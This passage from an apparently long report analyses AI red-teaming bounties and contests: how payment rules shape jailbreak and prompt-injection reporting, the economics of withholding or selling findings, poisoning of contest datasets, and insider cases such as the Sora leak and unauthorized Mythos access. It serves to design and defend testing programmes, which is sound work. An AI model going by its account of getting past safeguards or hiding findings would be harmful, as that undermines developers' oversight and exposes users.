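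There is less evidence from 2026, and the models in these comparisons are already old. FAR.AI's search got past Grok 4.5's safeguards but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that known methods can expose weak safeguards very cheaply, but that getting past the strongest ones takes something more. OpenAI's automated attacker may not be as good at other tasks as it is at finding prompt injections.

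The experts who beat Anthropic's third system combined skill with software. Some participants in Anthropic's first classifier test had also used other language models to develop their attacks, so human and automated testing already overlapped. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues that automation should support people rather than replace them, partly because red-teamers need chances to develop their expertise. If software takes over all the easy attacks, newcomers will have fewer chances to learn.

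Some open contests don't allow this combination. Gray Swan's ban on scripts and bots keeps its Arena fair to people who write attacks by hand, but it also excludes anyone working the way those experts did. A model could therefore do well on the Arena and still be vulnerable to a skilled person with the right tools.

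## What the money rewards

The way an organiser pays participants affects what they try and what they report. Suppose the bookshop pays the student $5 for every message that gets a discount from its chatbot. Once one message works, the student can earn another $5 by changing "novel" to "cookbook", which is much easier than looking for a different weakness. If the shop instead pays $100 to the first person who gets a discount on every title, the student has little reason to report a trick that works only on cookbooks.

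### Pay per success

Gray Swan's contests come closest to paying for each success, because successes move entrants up the leaderboards. The 2025 agent challenge offered $171,800 to almost 2,000 participants, an average of about $86 each, or $2.77 for each of the 62,000 successful attacks. The average participant made about 900 attempts. The later prompt injection contest was much smaller but also averaged $86 a participant. However, the people at the top of a leaderboard earn far more than the rest, many of whom presumably get nothing.

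The table compares the two contests with three exercises that paid on other terms.

| Exercise | Prize money | Per participant | Per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena agent challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | $86 | $2.77 per successful attack |
| Arena prompt injection contest | $40,000 | $86 | $4.63 per successful attack |
| Anthropic's first classifier test | About $92,000, without the surveys | $503 per active participant | $814 per report |
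| Anthropic's public challenge | $55,000 | $162 per person who passed at least one question | $13,750 per winning entry |
| DEF CON flaw reports, 2024 | $7,400 | $15 | $37 per report submitted |

At under $5 per successful attack, an organiser can collect many examples, which suits a company that wants to train a filter on them. But an entrant with one working attack will often earn more by rewording it than by looking for a new idea. The rewordings show how widely a weakness extends, but the organiser probably learns little from them after the first few hundred.

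Bounties for ordinary software flaws deal with this by paying once for each underlying cause. Under rules that Anthropic has published on HackerOne, apparently for its software bounty, several vulnerabilities with the same cause earn a single reward. An engineer can usually tell whether two flaws share a cause by finding the faulty code. It is harder to tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness, because often nobody knows exactly why either one worked.

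### Pay for the first finder

In its spring 2026 biology bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak. A tester who values her time at $100 an hour and expects to spend 40 hours on the attempt is giving up $4,000, so the prize is worth pursuing only if she has at least a 16% chance of winning it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody else will find a jailbreak before she does, she needs at least a 32% chance of finding one at all. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July, those thresholds fell to 8% and 16%.

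Few people can expect odds like that against the strongest filters. Participants in Anthropic's bounty spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its newest published system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, the true rate is probably no higher than one per 580 hours, so an average participant would have less than a 7% chance of finding one in 40 hours. At Anthropic's top reward of $35,000, that chance is worth less than $2,500. Smaller rewards for partial success would add something, but our tester would probably still lose money.

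The people who take part anyway must be more skilled than average, value their time less, enjoy the work or want something besides the bounty. Someone who values their time at $20 an hour needs only a 3.2% chance of winning $25,000 to break even. A prize paid only to the first person to succeed therefore attracts hobbyists and students, as well as experts who are confident of winning, but may put off competent professionals with paying clients.

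The money also encourages haste. A tester whose method works some of the time has a reason to submit it immediately and explain it later. Once someone has won, nobody else is paid for finding the same weakness independently, even though a second discovery would show the developer that the weakness is easy to find.

Organisers can decide after the event to pay more people than the rules require. The two prizes in Anthropic's public challenge were only for the first to succeed, according to HackerOne, but Anthropic paid all four winners, which cost it $25,000 more than it had announced. The extra money can't have influenced how hard people worked that week, because they didn't know about it.

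### All or nothing

A tester who got the model to answer four of the five questions in OpenAI's spring bounty wasn't guaranteed a reward. OpenAI said it might pay smaller sums for partial success, but testers couldn't know what, if anything, it would pay until they had submitted their report. Some would sensibly keep the method to themselves and work on the fifth question until the deadline. If they failed and never reported the method, OpenAI wouldn't learn that someone could get four dangerous answers out of its model.

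Anthropic has avoided the worst of this by paying more for methods that answer more questions. Before testing the third of the filter systems described in the previous section, it raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks and paid less for methods that answered fewer questions, according to Cunningham and colleagues. It also added 5% for each answer with at least three quarters of the detail that an unguarded model would give.

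The new scale directs testers towards the jailbreaks that Anthropic most fears, but it also makes the test results harder to interpret. A method that gets answers to six of the eight questions still reveals a serious weakness, but if Anthropic pays less for it, some testers may not finish and submit it. The later filters would then look stronger than they are. The sample questions and grading criteria that Anthropic began giving participants would have had the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the published counts which effect was larger.

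### Pay for an accepted report

At the DEF CON conference in August 2024, the AI Village paid people for well-documented flaws in an AI system. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercise from the judges' side. Over two days, 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

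A "flaw" in this exercise was behaviour that contradicted the model's documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with ambitious claims. According to a participant's account published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one claim was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A single bad answer doesn't disprove that, so participants had to collect a sample. AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* summarised the rule by saying that the judges would pay if a report made them change the documentation. It also warned that the judges were "not interested in a small collection of jailbreak examples".

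Many of the hackers sent in single jailbreaks anyway. On the first day, the judges responded by offering $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants realised they could mass-produce jailbreaks and earn $50 for each. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, though they still paid it for other single prompts.

The judges' first rejections annoyed one security engineer. The $50 awards encouraged him, but he was annoyed again when they stopped. After talking with the judges several times, he produced systematic evidence and won two $500 awards, plus $1,000 for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he wouldn't have persisted without both the early payments and the higher standard that followed. They recommend that organisers pay mainly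 for systematic flaws but recognise single examples up to a limit.

CSET's author also began with a jailbreak. On the second day, the author submitted eight prompts that led OLMo to give false legal advice. A judge said that 20 would qualify for the higher reward, so the author wrote 12 more and won the prize for the best single submission. The judges then changed the documentation to warn users not to rely on the model for legal advice. The judge's comment and the prospect of more money had led the author to turn a promising report into a convincing one in about an afternoon.

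This kind of help takes a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review, and the organisers also effectively ran a help desk. Spot checks found several reports whose claims didn't match their data, which the judges could detect because the software had logged every prompt and answer. Participants can earn money only for flaws that somebody on the panel can judge. According to CSET, the judges began to require submissions in English because they had trouble grading other languages.

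Paying only for accepted reports doesn't prevent bad ones, because participants lose little by sending them. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the project behind curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, some of them written with AI.

### Pay for time, and pay in free access

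Under hourly pay, a contractor who spends 40 hours on a model at $100 an hour earns $4,000 even if they find nothing. The developer can also ask for a record of everything the contractor tried, which few people would write up for a bounty that pays only for success. But a contractor who finds a jailbreak in the first hour may lose 39 hours' pay by reporting it, unless the contract guarantees the full fee. A contractor can also work slowly without losing pay, at least until the developer notices.

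Bounties cost developers much less per hour than hourly pay, because participants bear the risk of finding nothing. Anthropic's first classifier test cost about $19.50 an hour over an estimated 4,720 hours, and the public challenge cost at most $5.50 an hour. At $100 an hour, the first test would have cost $472,000. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a few hundred hours from people it can direct and several thousand from self-selected participants.

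Bounties also give participants free use of an expensive model, and some people may join for that alone. Cunningham and colleagues tried to remove such people from the statistics by leaving out the queries of participants whom the filters had hardly ever blocked. They don't give the number of people involved or say that Anthropic expelled anybody. The adjustment matters because harmless queries make a filter look stronger by increasing the number of attempts without adding to the weaknesses found.

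The cut-off is crude. It includes someone who triggers the filters on one query in fifteen, whatever the other fourteen were for, and it would exclude an attacker skilled enough to have no more than one query in twenty blocked.

Anthropic also stopped giving participants credits for its programming interface and now gives them a special model name that uses no credits. Cunningham and colleagues say this made things easier for participants and prevented misuse of the platform. Participants could presumably spend the credits on other things, whereas the special name gives access to only one model.

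### What the instructions ask for

Organisers influence participants through instructions as well as money. In their simulation, Feffer and colleagues varied only the instructions given to an AI attacker. They began with five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the British AI Security Institute and KAIST, a South Korean university. A language model then rewrote each set to target harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds. The rewrites had three levels of detail, naming the broad type of harm, a narrower category within it, or one specific harm in that category.

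This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set, and a fixed procedure refined them. Five openly available models received every refined prompt, and a separate model judged the results.

The broadest and the most specific descriptions of harm led to more successful attacks than the middle level. Short and long instructions did better than medium-length ones. Feffer and colleagues found these patterns, and the effects of examples and definitions mentioned earlier, again when they used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

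The results on level of detail are more convincing than those on length, examples and definitions, because Feffer and colleagues varied the level of detail deliberately. The other features largely came with the five original texts, so another difference between, for example, Meta's instructions and Gray Swan's could explain the results for those features. The lower success rate with explicit definitions of harm isn't necessarily a drawback, because careful definitions may stop testers from submitting trivial cases that would otherwise have counted.

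Nobody paid the AI attackers, so an organiser can't use the simulation to decide whether to offer $50 or $500. The finding that examples help fits Anthropic's experience. Cunningham and colleagues say that sample questions and grading criteria improved the reports they received, though they give no figures.

### A critic's complaints, checked

In June 2026, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticised OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty for low payouts and too strict a test of reliability. It also criticised the developers' bounties for unexplained decisions. Its main objections to Anthropic's programme were about who can enter.

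The essay reports that OpenAI's programme had rewarded six findings, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. It calls this meagre for a programme that it says began in July 2025. But OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026, so it probably gave the six rewards over about three months rather than eleven. The July date may come from the biology bounty, which did begin then. A few days after the March launch, the technology news site DIGIT found two rewards averaging $500.

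The payments were still small, but so were those for ordinary software flaws. DIGIT reports that OpenAI's security programme recently paid $590.95 on average. Infosecurity Magazine counted 409 rewards in that programme since April 2023, or nearly 12 a month, compared with roughly two a month for safety. Safety reports can earn up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

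The complaint about reliability is partly right. OpenAI's announcement requires an attack to work at least half the time, but it states this only for prompt injections that hijack an agent or leak a user's data. The essay itself quotes a rule under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show they weren't a fluke.

A 50% success rate is still a high bar for this kind of attack. A criminal who sends the same hidden instruction to 1,000 people could get 50 victims from a method that works 5% of the time. But the rule does save OpenAI a lot of checking. Testers have a 97% chance of seeing a flaw at least once in five tries if it works half the time, but they need 59 tries for a 95% chance if it works 5% of the time. OpenAI could leave that work to researchers by paying for rarer flaws if they come with enough logged attempts, much as the DEF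 CON judges did.

Reports must also concern a problem that OpenAI can address through clear recommended steps, which seems to me a more restrictive condition. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the programme's stated goal as "to reward for bug fixes". A researcher who finds a serious weakness that nobody knows how to fix may therefore earn less than one who finds a minor weakness with an obvious fix.

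The complaint about unexplained decisions is the best supported. SecurityWeek confirms that OpenAI decides at its own discretion whether to pay and how much. Anthropic keeps the same discretion in its jailbreak bounty. The essay suggests that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with dangerous details removed. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at DEF CON, where many participants didn't know what a good report looked like.

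OpenAI has since raised some of its rewards, though there is no sign that the essay was the reason. It doubled the top biology reward in July, and on 2 November it announced higher rewards for software flaws, with a base of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security.

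The new scheme also adds bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* lists 15% for a high-quality report and 30% for a flaw in a recently launched feature. Frequent contributors also get a "loyalty" bonus for past reports, which is unrelated to a loyalty check. At the top level, this bonus must also be about 15%, because the three bonuses together raise a $100,000 reward to $171,925. In OpenAI's example, the reward for a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

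These changes partly answer a complaint about low pay for software flaws. They don't cover jailbreaks, so most of the essay's argument is unaffected.

### Report it or keep it

Once a tester has found a weakness, the 40 hours are gone and only the choice of what to do with it remains. If money were all that mattered, the tester would compare two amounts:

- **Reporting:** the bounty × the chance that nobody has reported the weakness already × the chance that the organiser accepts the report.
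- **Selling:** the outside price − (the chance of getting caught × the cost of getting caught).

Suppose the bounty is $50,000, the tester expects an 80% chance of being the first to report a jailbreak, and the organiser accepts three quarters of first reports. Reporting is then worth $30,000. If selling the jailbreak carries a 10% chance of losing a career worth $100,000, the expected penalty is $10,000, so a buyer would have to offer more than $40,000. Under the old bounty of $25,000, any offer above $25,000 would have been enough. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that a developer can compete with a buyer by making fairer and more predictable decisions as well as by paying more. If the organiser accepted nine in ten first reports instead of three in four, reporting would be worth $36,000 without a larger bounty.

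People often use the market in software flaws to estimate what outside buyers would pay. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that one zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, can cost $50,000 to $100,000. The article gives this figure alongside comments from Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models. He would need to buy such flaws to build a realistic cybersecurity test, and says he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. This is one potential buyer's account, and the price of a particular flaw must depend heavily on the software. But if the figure is roughly right, OpenAI's new base reward of $30,000 for a critical flaw is below the market price, and only its exceptional rewards are competitive.

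Axios gives no price for jailbreaks, but there are reasons to expect a lower one. Many people find jailbreaks for fun and post them online for free. One aim listed on Anthropic's bounty page is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through one official channel. A buyer also has to use the jailbreak on the developer's own service, where the developer may notice it and block it for everyone at once, whereas a flaw in installed software can remain useful until each owner updates. A sensible buyer also wouldn't pay much more than it costs to find another jailbreak. FAR.AI found one for Grok 4.5 for about $58, so few people could charge thousands for one. By the same reasoning, a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol could sell for much more, because FAR.AI spent far more on those models and found nothing.

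Prompt injections are probably closer to ordinary software flaws than jailbreaks are. A jailbreak mostly gives its user forbidden answers, but a thief with a reliable way to hijack other people's agents could get into thousands of mailboxes and profit directly. If a market like the one for software flaws develops, I expect it to start with prompt injections, and OpenAI's published maximum of $7,500 might then look very low.

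Treating reporting and selling as alternatives also oversimplifies, because someone can do both with the same finding. They could sell a jailbreak and then report it, although a buyer who suspected this would pay less. An NDA makes a second sale riskier but not impossible. Most testers presumably wouldn't consider selling at any of these prices, and a participant who withholds a finding out of loyalty to someone else may not want money for it.

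Even an honest tester may have a reason to delay reporting a flaw. Anyone who had a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in June and held it until 9 July could have earned $50,000 instead of $25,000, if nobody else reported one first. OpenAI's November scheme for software flaws reduced this temptation by applying the new rates to reports still awaiting payment and paying the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. A developer that does this every time it raises its rewards gives testers much less reason to delay.

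## What a participant with hidden loyalties could do

Suppose the student whom the bookshop pays to attack its chatbot has an aunt who owns the shop across the road. The student finds three messages that make the chatbot give a discount, reports two of them and gives the third to the aunt. The bookshop fixes two weaknesses and concludes that its chatbot is more secure than it is. A bigger reward might not have changed this, because the student wasn't doing it for money.

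A hidden loyalty is any attachment or hostility, unknown to the organiser, that gives a participant a reason to act against the developer. The participant may be loyal to a government, a criminal group, a rival developer or a political cause, or may hold a grudge over a rejected job application. An intelligence service would like its agent to stay unnoticed for years, while a campaigner usually wants publicity. A criminal group needs a flaw it can use or sell before the developer fixes it. A rival may care less about jailbreaks than about what the next model can do and when it will go on sale.

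Some people have divided loyalties they didn't choose. A tester may wish the developer well but live under a law that requires them to report their findings to a ministry, or have relatives whom a government can threaten.

### Disliking AI is a different matter

Bettridge, the Blizzard engineer who told Forbes he had never fully supported AI, earned too little from Gray Swan's challenges for money to explain much of his effort. His amusement at watching models fail probably explains more of it, at least in the early months.

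During a contest, the organiser and a participant who wants the model to fail both want attacks to succeed. Their interests differ only after an attack has worked, when the organiser wants to fix the weakness and a hostile participant wants it to remain. An organiser that turned away everyone with doubts about AI would therefore lose some of its most motivated testers.

### What each kind of harm requires

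If a model is on sale, any customer can discover a jailbreak and keep quiet about it without special access. A tester in the programme who does the same can also give developers false reassurance. Gray Swan's *AI Red Teaming* describes a loop in which testers break a system, developers patch it and testers try again until it "holds steady or the attack vectors dry up". If the best tester withholds an attack, developers may wrongly conclude that this point has been reached.

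The damage from withholding a finding depends on how rare it is. Only one team in Anthropic's public challenge found a clear universal jailbreak. If its two members had kept the method secret, Anthropic might have concluded that its filters had held. Gray Swan's prompt injection contest produced thousands of successful attacks, so one person withholding a common trick would have made almost no difference. A large crowd gives some protection because somebody else may report the same weakness, but it helps least with rare and difficult findings, which a hostile participant would most want to keep.

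A programme also gives its participants cover. A developer may suspend a customer who keeps asking about pathogens, but a bounty participant has permission to ask.

Passing a finding on to someone who will use it is more harmful than keeping quiet, though customers can pass findings on too. Reporting the same finding to the developer doesn't entirely undo the harm, because the other recipient can use it until it is fixed. A patient agent might report most findings honestly to keep a place in the programme and pass on only a few. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a study of how China collects software flaws, compares them to raspberries because "they go bad fast". A spy agency therefore needs a steady supply. A tester who stays in a standing bounty from one model to the next could provide it more easily than one who joined for a week.

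A participant testing an unreleased model, which customers haven't seen, could tell a competitor what it does well or tell an investor that its launch is close. Hiding the developer's name, as Gray Swan does in some contests, makes this information less useful, but entrants can still describe what the model can do.

If the model also has no safeguards, a hostile participant can ask it for dangerous help. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so the extra harm comes only from what the unreleased model knows or can do that the best downloadable models don't or can't.

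Participants can also learn what the safeguards are designed to detect. Customers learn some of this by trial and error, since they can see when a filter blocks them. But participants in Anthropic's bounties may see test questions, grading criteria or unreleased filters. From these, a hostile participant can learn what the developer worries about and infer from the gaps what it may not be testing. This knowledge could stay useful longer than any single jailbreak, because a developer is more likely to patch one weakness than to rethink its whole list of forbidden topics.

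A hostile entrant could corrupt datasets built from contest submissions. Gray Swan reportedly trains its filter on attacks from the Arena, and researchers have reused such attacks to compare models. Someone who submitted misleading material in bulk could make a filter worse or a comparison less fair. A minority of the crowdworkers made most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 exercise, so one prolific person can supply a noticeable share of a dataset. Automated judges make such corruption harder by rejecting attacks that don't work. No organiser seems to have reported an attempt, which makes this the most speculative of the harms.

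Finally, participants can leak something confidential in protest, such as access to an unreleased product. Many customers publish jailbreaks for models on sale, but they have no secrets to give away. Protesters usually want the developer to know what they have done, so it can respond quickly.

| Harm | Extra access needed | Could a customer do it? | What taking part adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a finding | None, if the model is on sale | Yes | Permission to keep trying, and false reassurance for the developer |
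| Passing a finding on | None, if the model is on sale | Yes | Sometimes confirmation that it works; a head start if the model is unreleased |
| Revealing an unreleased model | Early access | No | The whole opportunity |
| Getting dangerous answers from an unguarded model | A version without safeguards | Only from models released for download | Whatever this model can do beyond those |
| Learning what the safeguards look for | Test questions, grading criteria or unreleased filters | Partly, by trial and error | Speed and certainty |
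| Corrupting data | Submissions that the organiser reuses | Perhaps slightly, if the developer trains on customers' chats | A direct route into the dataset |
| Leaking in protest | Something confidential | No | The secret, and sometimes the grievance |

### The chance of hostility and the harm it can do

Turning a spy away from a bounty doesn't stop the spy from buying a subscription. An organiser should therefore compare what a hostile person could do inside the programme with what the same person could do outside it. For each participant:

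Added risk = chance of hostility × (harm possible inside the programme − harm possible as a customer)

A hostile participant testing a model that is on sale with its usual safeguards can do little more harm than an ordinary customer, so even a high chance of hostility adds little risk. If the model is unreleased or has no safeguards, a customer can do almost none of the harm that a participant could, so nearly all of that harm comes from the participant's access.

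Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 2,000 strangers attack a model already on sale, one in 100 is hostile, and each hostile person can do $500 more damage than a customer could. The expected damage is 20 × $500, or $10,000. Then suppose a developer gives 20 carefully chosen people a model without safeguards. Only one in 1,000 such people is hostile, but each hostile person could do $10 million of damage. The expected damage is 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000. The second group creates 20 times the expected damage, even though it is a hundredth of the size and its members are a tenth as likely to be hostile.

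Adding up the damage person by person makes sense only if each hostile participant does separate harm. A secret can leak only once, so for leaks the organiser should estimate the chance that the group contains at least one hostile person. If one in 100 people is hostile, that chance is 84% for a group the size of Anthropic's first classifier test, which had 183 active participants, and 6% for a team of six.

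Nobody knows how likely a participant is to be hostile, and the chance probably varies between programmes. A government would have little reason to send an agent to test whether a model already on sale can reproduce song lyrics. An unguarded model with advanced biology knowledge is a much better target, so the programmes where a hostile person could do the most harm will probably also attract more hostile people. My figure of one in 1,000 for the private test could easily be too low.

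The formula also leaves out false reassurance. A participant can cause this by withholding a finding, even without extra access, but the developer would also have missed that finding if it had turned the participant away.

### The artists who leaked Sora

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, gave the public access to it. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that they were volunteers and addressed an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". The letter, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*, said OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners". The artists had come to believe that OpenAI wanted unpaid work and good publicity from them.

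Anyone could use the group's page to make ten-second videos. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) puts the group at around 20 people and says the page lasted three hours. Many more artists sympathised. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* counts over 600 who signed the letter.

OpenAI rejected the accusations, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). It said that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. They only had to use it responsibly and keep confidential details to themselves. OpenAI also appears to have cut off every early user, including artists who had nothing to do with the leak.

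This case involved testing an AI system, though most of the work seems to have been creative and nobody was paying the artists to attack anything. It fits the extra-access argument well, because ordinary customers had no access to Sora to share. The harm was small because Sora ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could switch off the access the artists had shared. If they had been able to copy the model itself, OpenAI couldn't have got it back.

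Their loyalty was to other artists, and it may not have been hidden when they joined. In the letter, they objected to how OpenAI had treated them as testers. A developer's treatment of testers could therefore create a conflict of interest in someone who had none when they were admitted.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says that Anthropic shared it with a dozen launch partners and about 40 other organisations for defensive use. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg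 News reports*, 2026).

The forum's members look for information about unreleased models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces part of the Bloomberg article, which says they used one person's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor and guessed where Anthropic kept the model. The guess drew on details from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps developers train AI. The person also had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them.

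That last detail makes this the closest documented case to a disloyal tester. However, the published accounts don't say that the evaluation work was red-teaming, or that the person took the job to get at secret models. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and had used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites. The group avoided asking Mythos about cybersecurity to try to escape Anthropic's notice. The screenshots and live demonstration that Bloomberg saw are good evidence that the group had access. The public evidence that it did no harm is mainly the source's word.

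The Decoder reports that, according to the same source, the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it was investigating and had so far found no breach beyond the contractor's systems. No serious harm seems to have followed, but Futurism points out that less scrupulous people could have gained access the same way without Anthropic knowing.

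Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that a preview of Mythos had helped it find and fix 271 vulnerabilities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). A hostile group with access to the model could have looked for similar flaws in other software and told nobody, an opportunity that no subscription would have given it.

David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If 3,000 people had access and one in 1,000 was hostile, Anthropic should have expected about three hostile users. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. That worry is reasonable, but he offered no direct evidence.

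The Next Web blames the breach on a gap between Anthropic's controls over its own systems and the contractor's controls. The contractor's worker presumably didn't need access to Mythos for the job. Narrower permissions would have prevented this breach even if nobody had vetted the worker's outside interests.

### What happened to China's hacking contests

The best evidence of contest findings reaching a government comes from ordinary software security, so it is only an analogy for AI testing. Pwn2Own, an international contest founded in 2007, pays people to break into widely used software and reports the flaws to the companies that make it. In a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Dustin Childs, a Pwn2Own organiser, recalls that Chinese companies won the top title at every contest from 2016 until they stopped taking part. They followed the same rules as everyone else, and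 the software makers received their findings.

In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360, argued that flaws discovered by Chinese experts should stay in China. No Chinese team came to the hacking contest Pwn2Own the next year, and China started its own contest, the Tianfu Cup. Qixun Zhao, a researcher at Qihoo 360, won the top prize of $200,000 for taking control of a fully updated iPhone. Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*, an extract from MIT Technology Review, reports that US officials trace an attack on China's Muslim minority to that contest. Zhao denied any involvement and said he couldn't remember who received the code after his win. He also suggested that the attackers probably used it only after Apple's fix, but Threatpost notes that Google and Apple both documented earlier use.

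A June 2018 rule may help explain how a winning entry could reach the state. CSET's translation, *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions* (2018), tells contestants to promptly report to the police any flaws that may endanger national security or the public interest. It says they should also notify the product's maker. The notice doesn't specify whom to notify first, although Bloomberg's report says the government must be told first.

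Under the same notice, people who compete abroad must not report flaws to foreign organisations if those flaws may endanger China's national security or the public interest. Gray Swan's Arena admits entrants from China, so an entrant there could find a flaw that they are supposed to submit under the contest's rules but forbidden to hand over under the notice. It is unclear whether the Chinese authorities would treat a jailbreak as this kind of flaw. They might be more likely to include a prompt injection that takes over an agent, because it resembles ordinary hacking.

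China widened its collection of vulnerabilities in 2021. According to Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, rules that took effect on 1 September that year require makers of network products to ensure that flaws are fixed. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* adds that researchers may not publish details before the maker has had a reasonable chance to release a fix, which security researchers elsewhere would consider good practice. More controversially, the rules require flaws to be reported to the state within two days.

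That duty falls mainly on companies. The provisions use the word "encourages" for other organisations and individuals, according to HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021). But when an individual tells a company about a flaw, the company's own 48-hour deadline starts, as Cary and Del Rosso point out. The industry ministry then shares the report with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency centre, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. If these rules cover AI weaknesses, a Chinese developer that received contest findings about its own model might have to pass them on, whatever the entrants intended.

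Regulators enforced the duty when they suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software that Alibaba didn't make. Cary and Del Rosso also describe a separate scheme in which 151 security companies report at least 1,955 flaws a year to the Ministry of State Security, at least 141 of them critical. They think the ministry "almost certainly" considers these for use in attacks.

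The effect of the 2021 rules is harder to show. Microsoft saw Chinese hacking groups use more previously unknown flaws after the rules began, and it called the rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. China's foreign ministry told Bloomberg that the rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support reporting flaws to product makers, including foreign ones.

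Leaked files attributed to i-Soon, a Chinese security firm, include a chat about asking the police ministry for flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. The researcher Winnona DeSombre Bernsen concluded from the files that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The contest returned in January 2026 after a two-year break, and the ministry now runs it, according to Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*.

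Western governments keep flaws for their own use too. Greg Austin, who has advised governments on China's cyber policy, told Bloomberg that American intelligence agencies do so to attack foreign systems. One difference, according to Childs, is that the US National Security Agency doesn't force researchers to hand over their findings. An American tester could still give the agency a flaw voluntarily.

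An organiser would be wrong to distrust testers just because they are Chinese. Chinese teams won Pwn2Own and reported what they found. The change in 2018 was in their government's instructions, which a contest organiser could learn about from published rules without knowing anything about an individual's character.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has placed thousands of remote IT workers in foreign companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn wages for the government. These cases come from ordinary hiring, so they too are an analogy for paying outsiders to attack AI systems. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains office staff to recognise scams, disclosed that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check using a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI. The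 company noticed only when his work computer began loading malicious software, and it said it lost no data.

A year later an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped such workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers would seem to be in the United States. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

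An AI bounty that asks for a name and an email address would presumably be easier to get into than a company like KnowBe4. The Arena bars people in North Korea, but that helps only if the organiser can tell where an entrant is. Most of these workers seem to want a salary, so one who joined a bounty might report every finding promptly to collect the money. The developer would then get honest work but unknowingly pay a government under sanctions. The danger grows if the worker gets access to something worth stealing. The FBI has warned that some of these workers copied their employers' code and demanded money to keep it private.

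### Why nobody has caught one

None of the published accounts of the AI contests, bounties and contracts discussed so far describes a hostile agent among the participants. The Sora and Mythos cases come closest, but the Sora artists were protesting their own treatment and the Mythos group reportedly acted out of curiosity.

This is only weak evidence that hostile participants are rare. Both incidents became public because insiders wanted to talk. The artists published a letter, and somebody who knew the Mythos group gave Bloomberg a demonstration. An agent who joined a bounty, reported a few ordinary jailbreaks and sent the best one to an employer would look like any other moderately successful participant. A developer that caught such a person might also prefer not to announce it.

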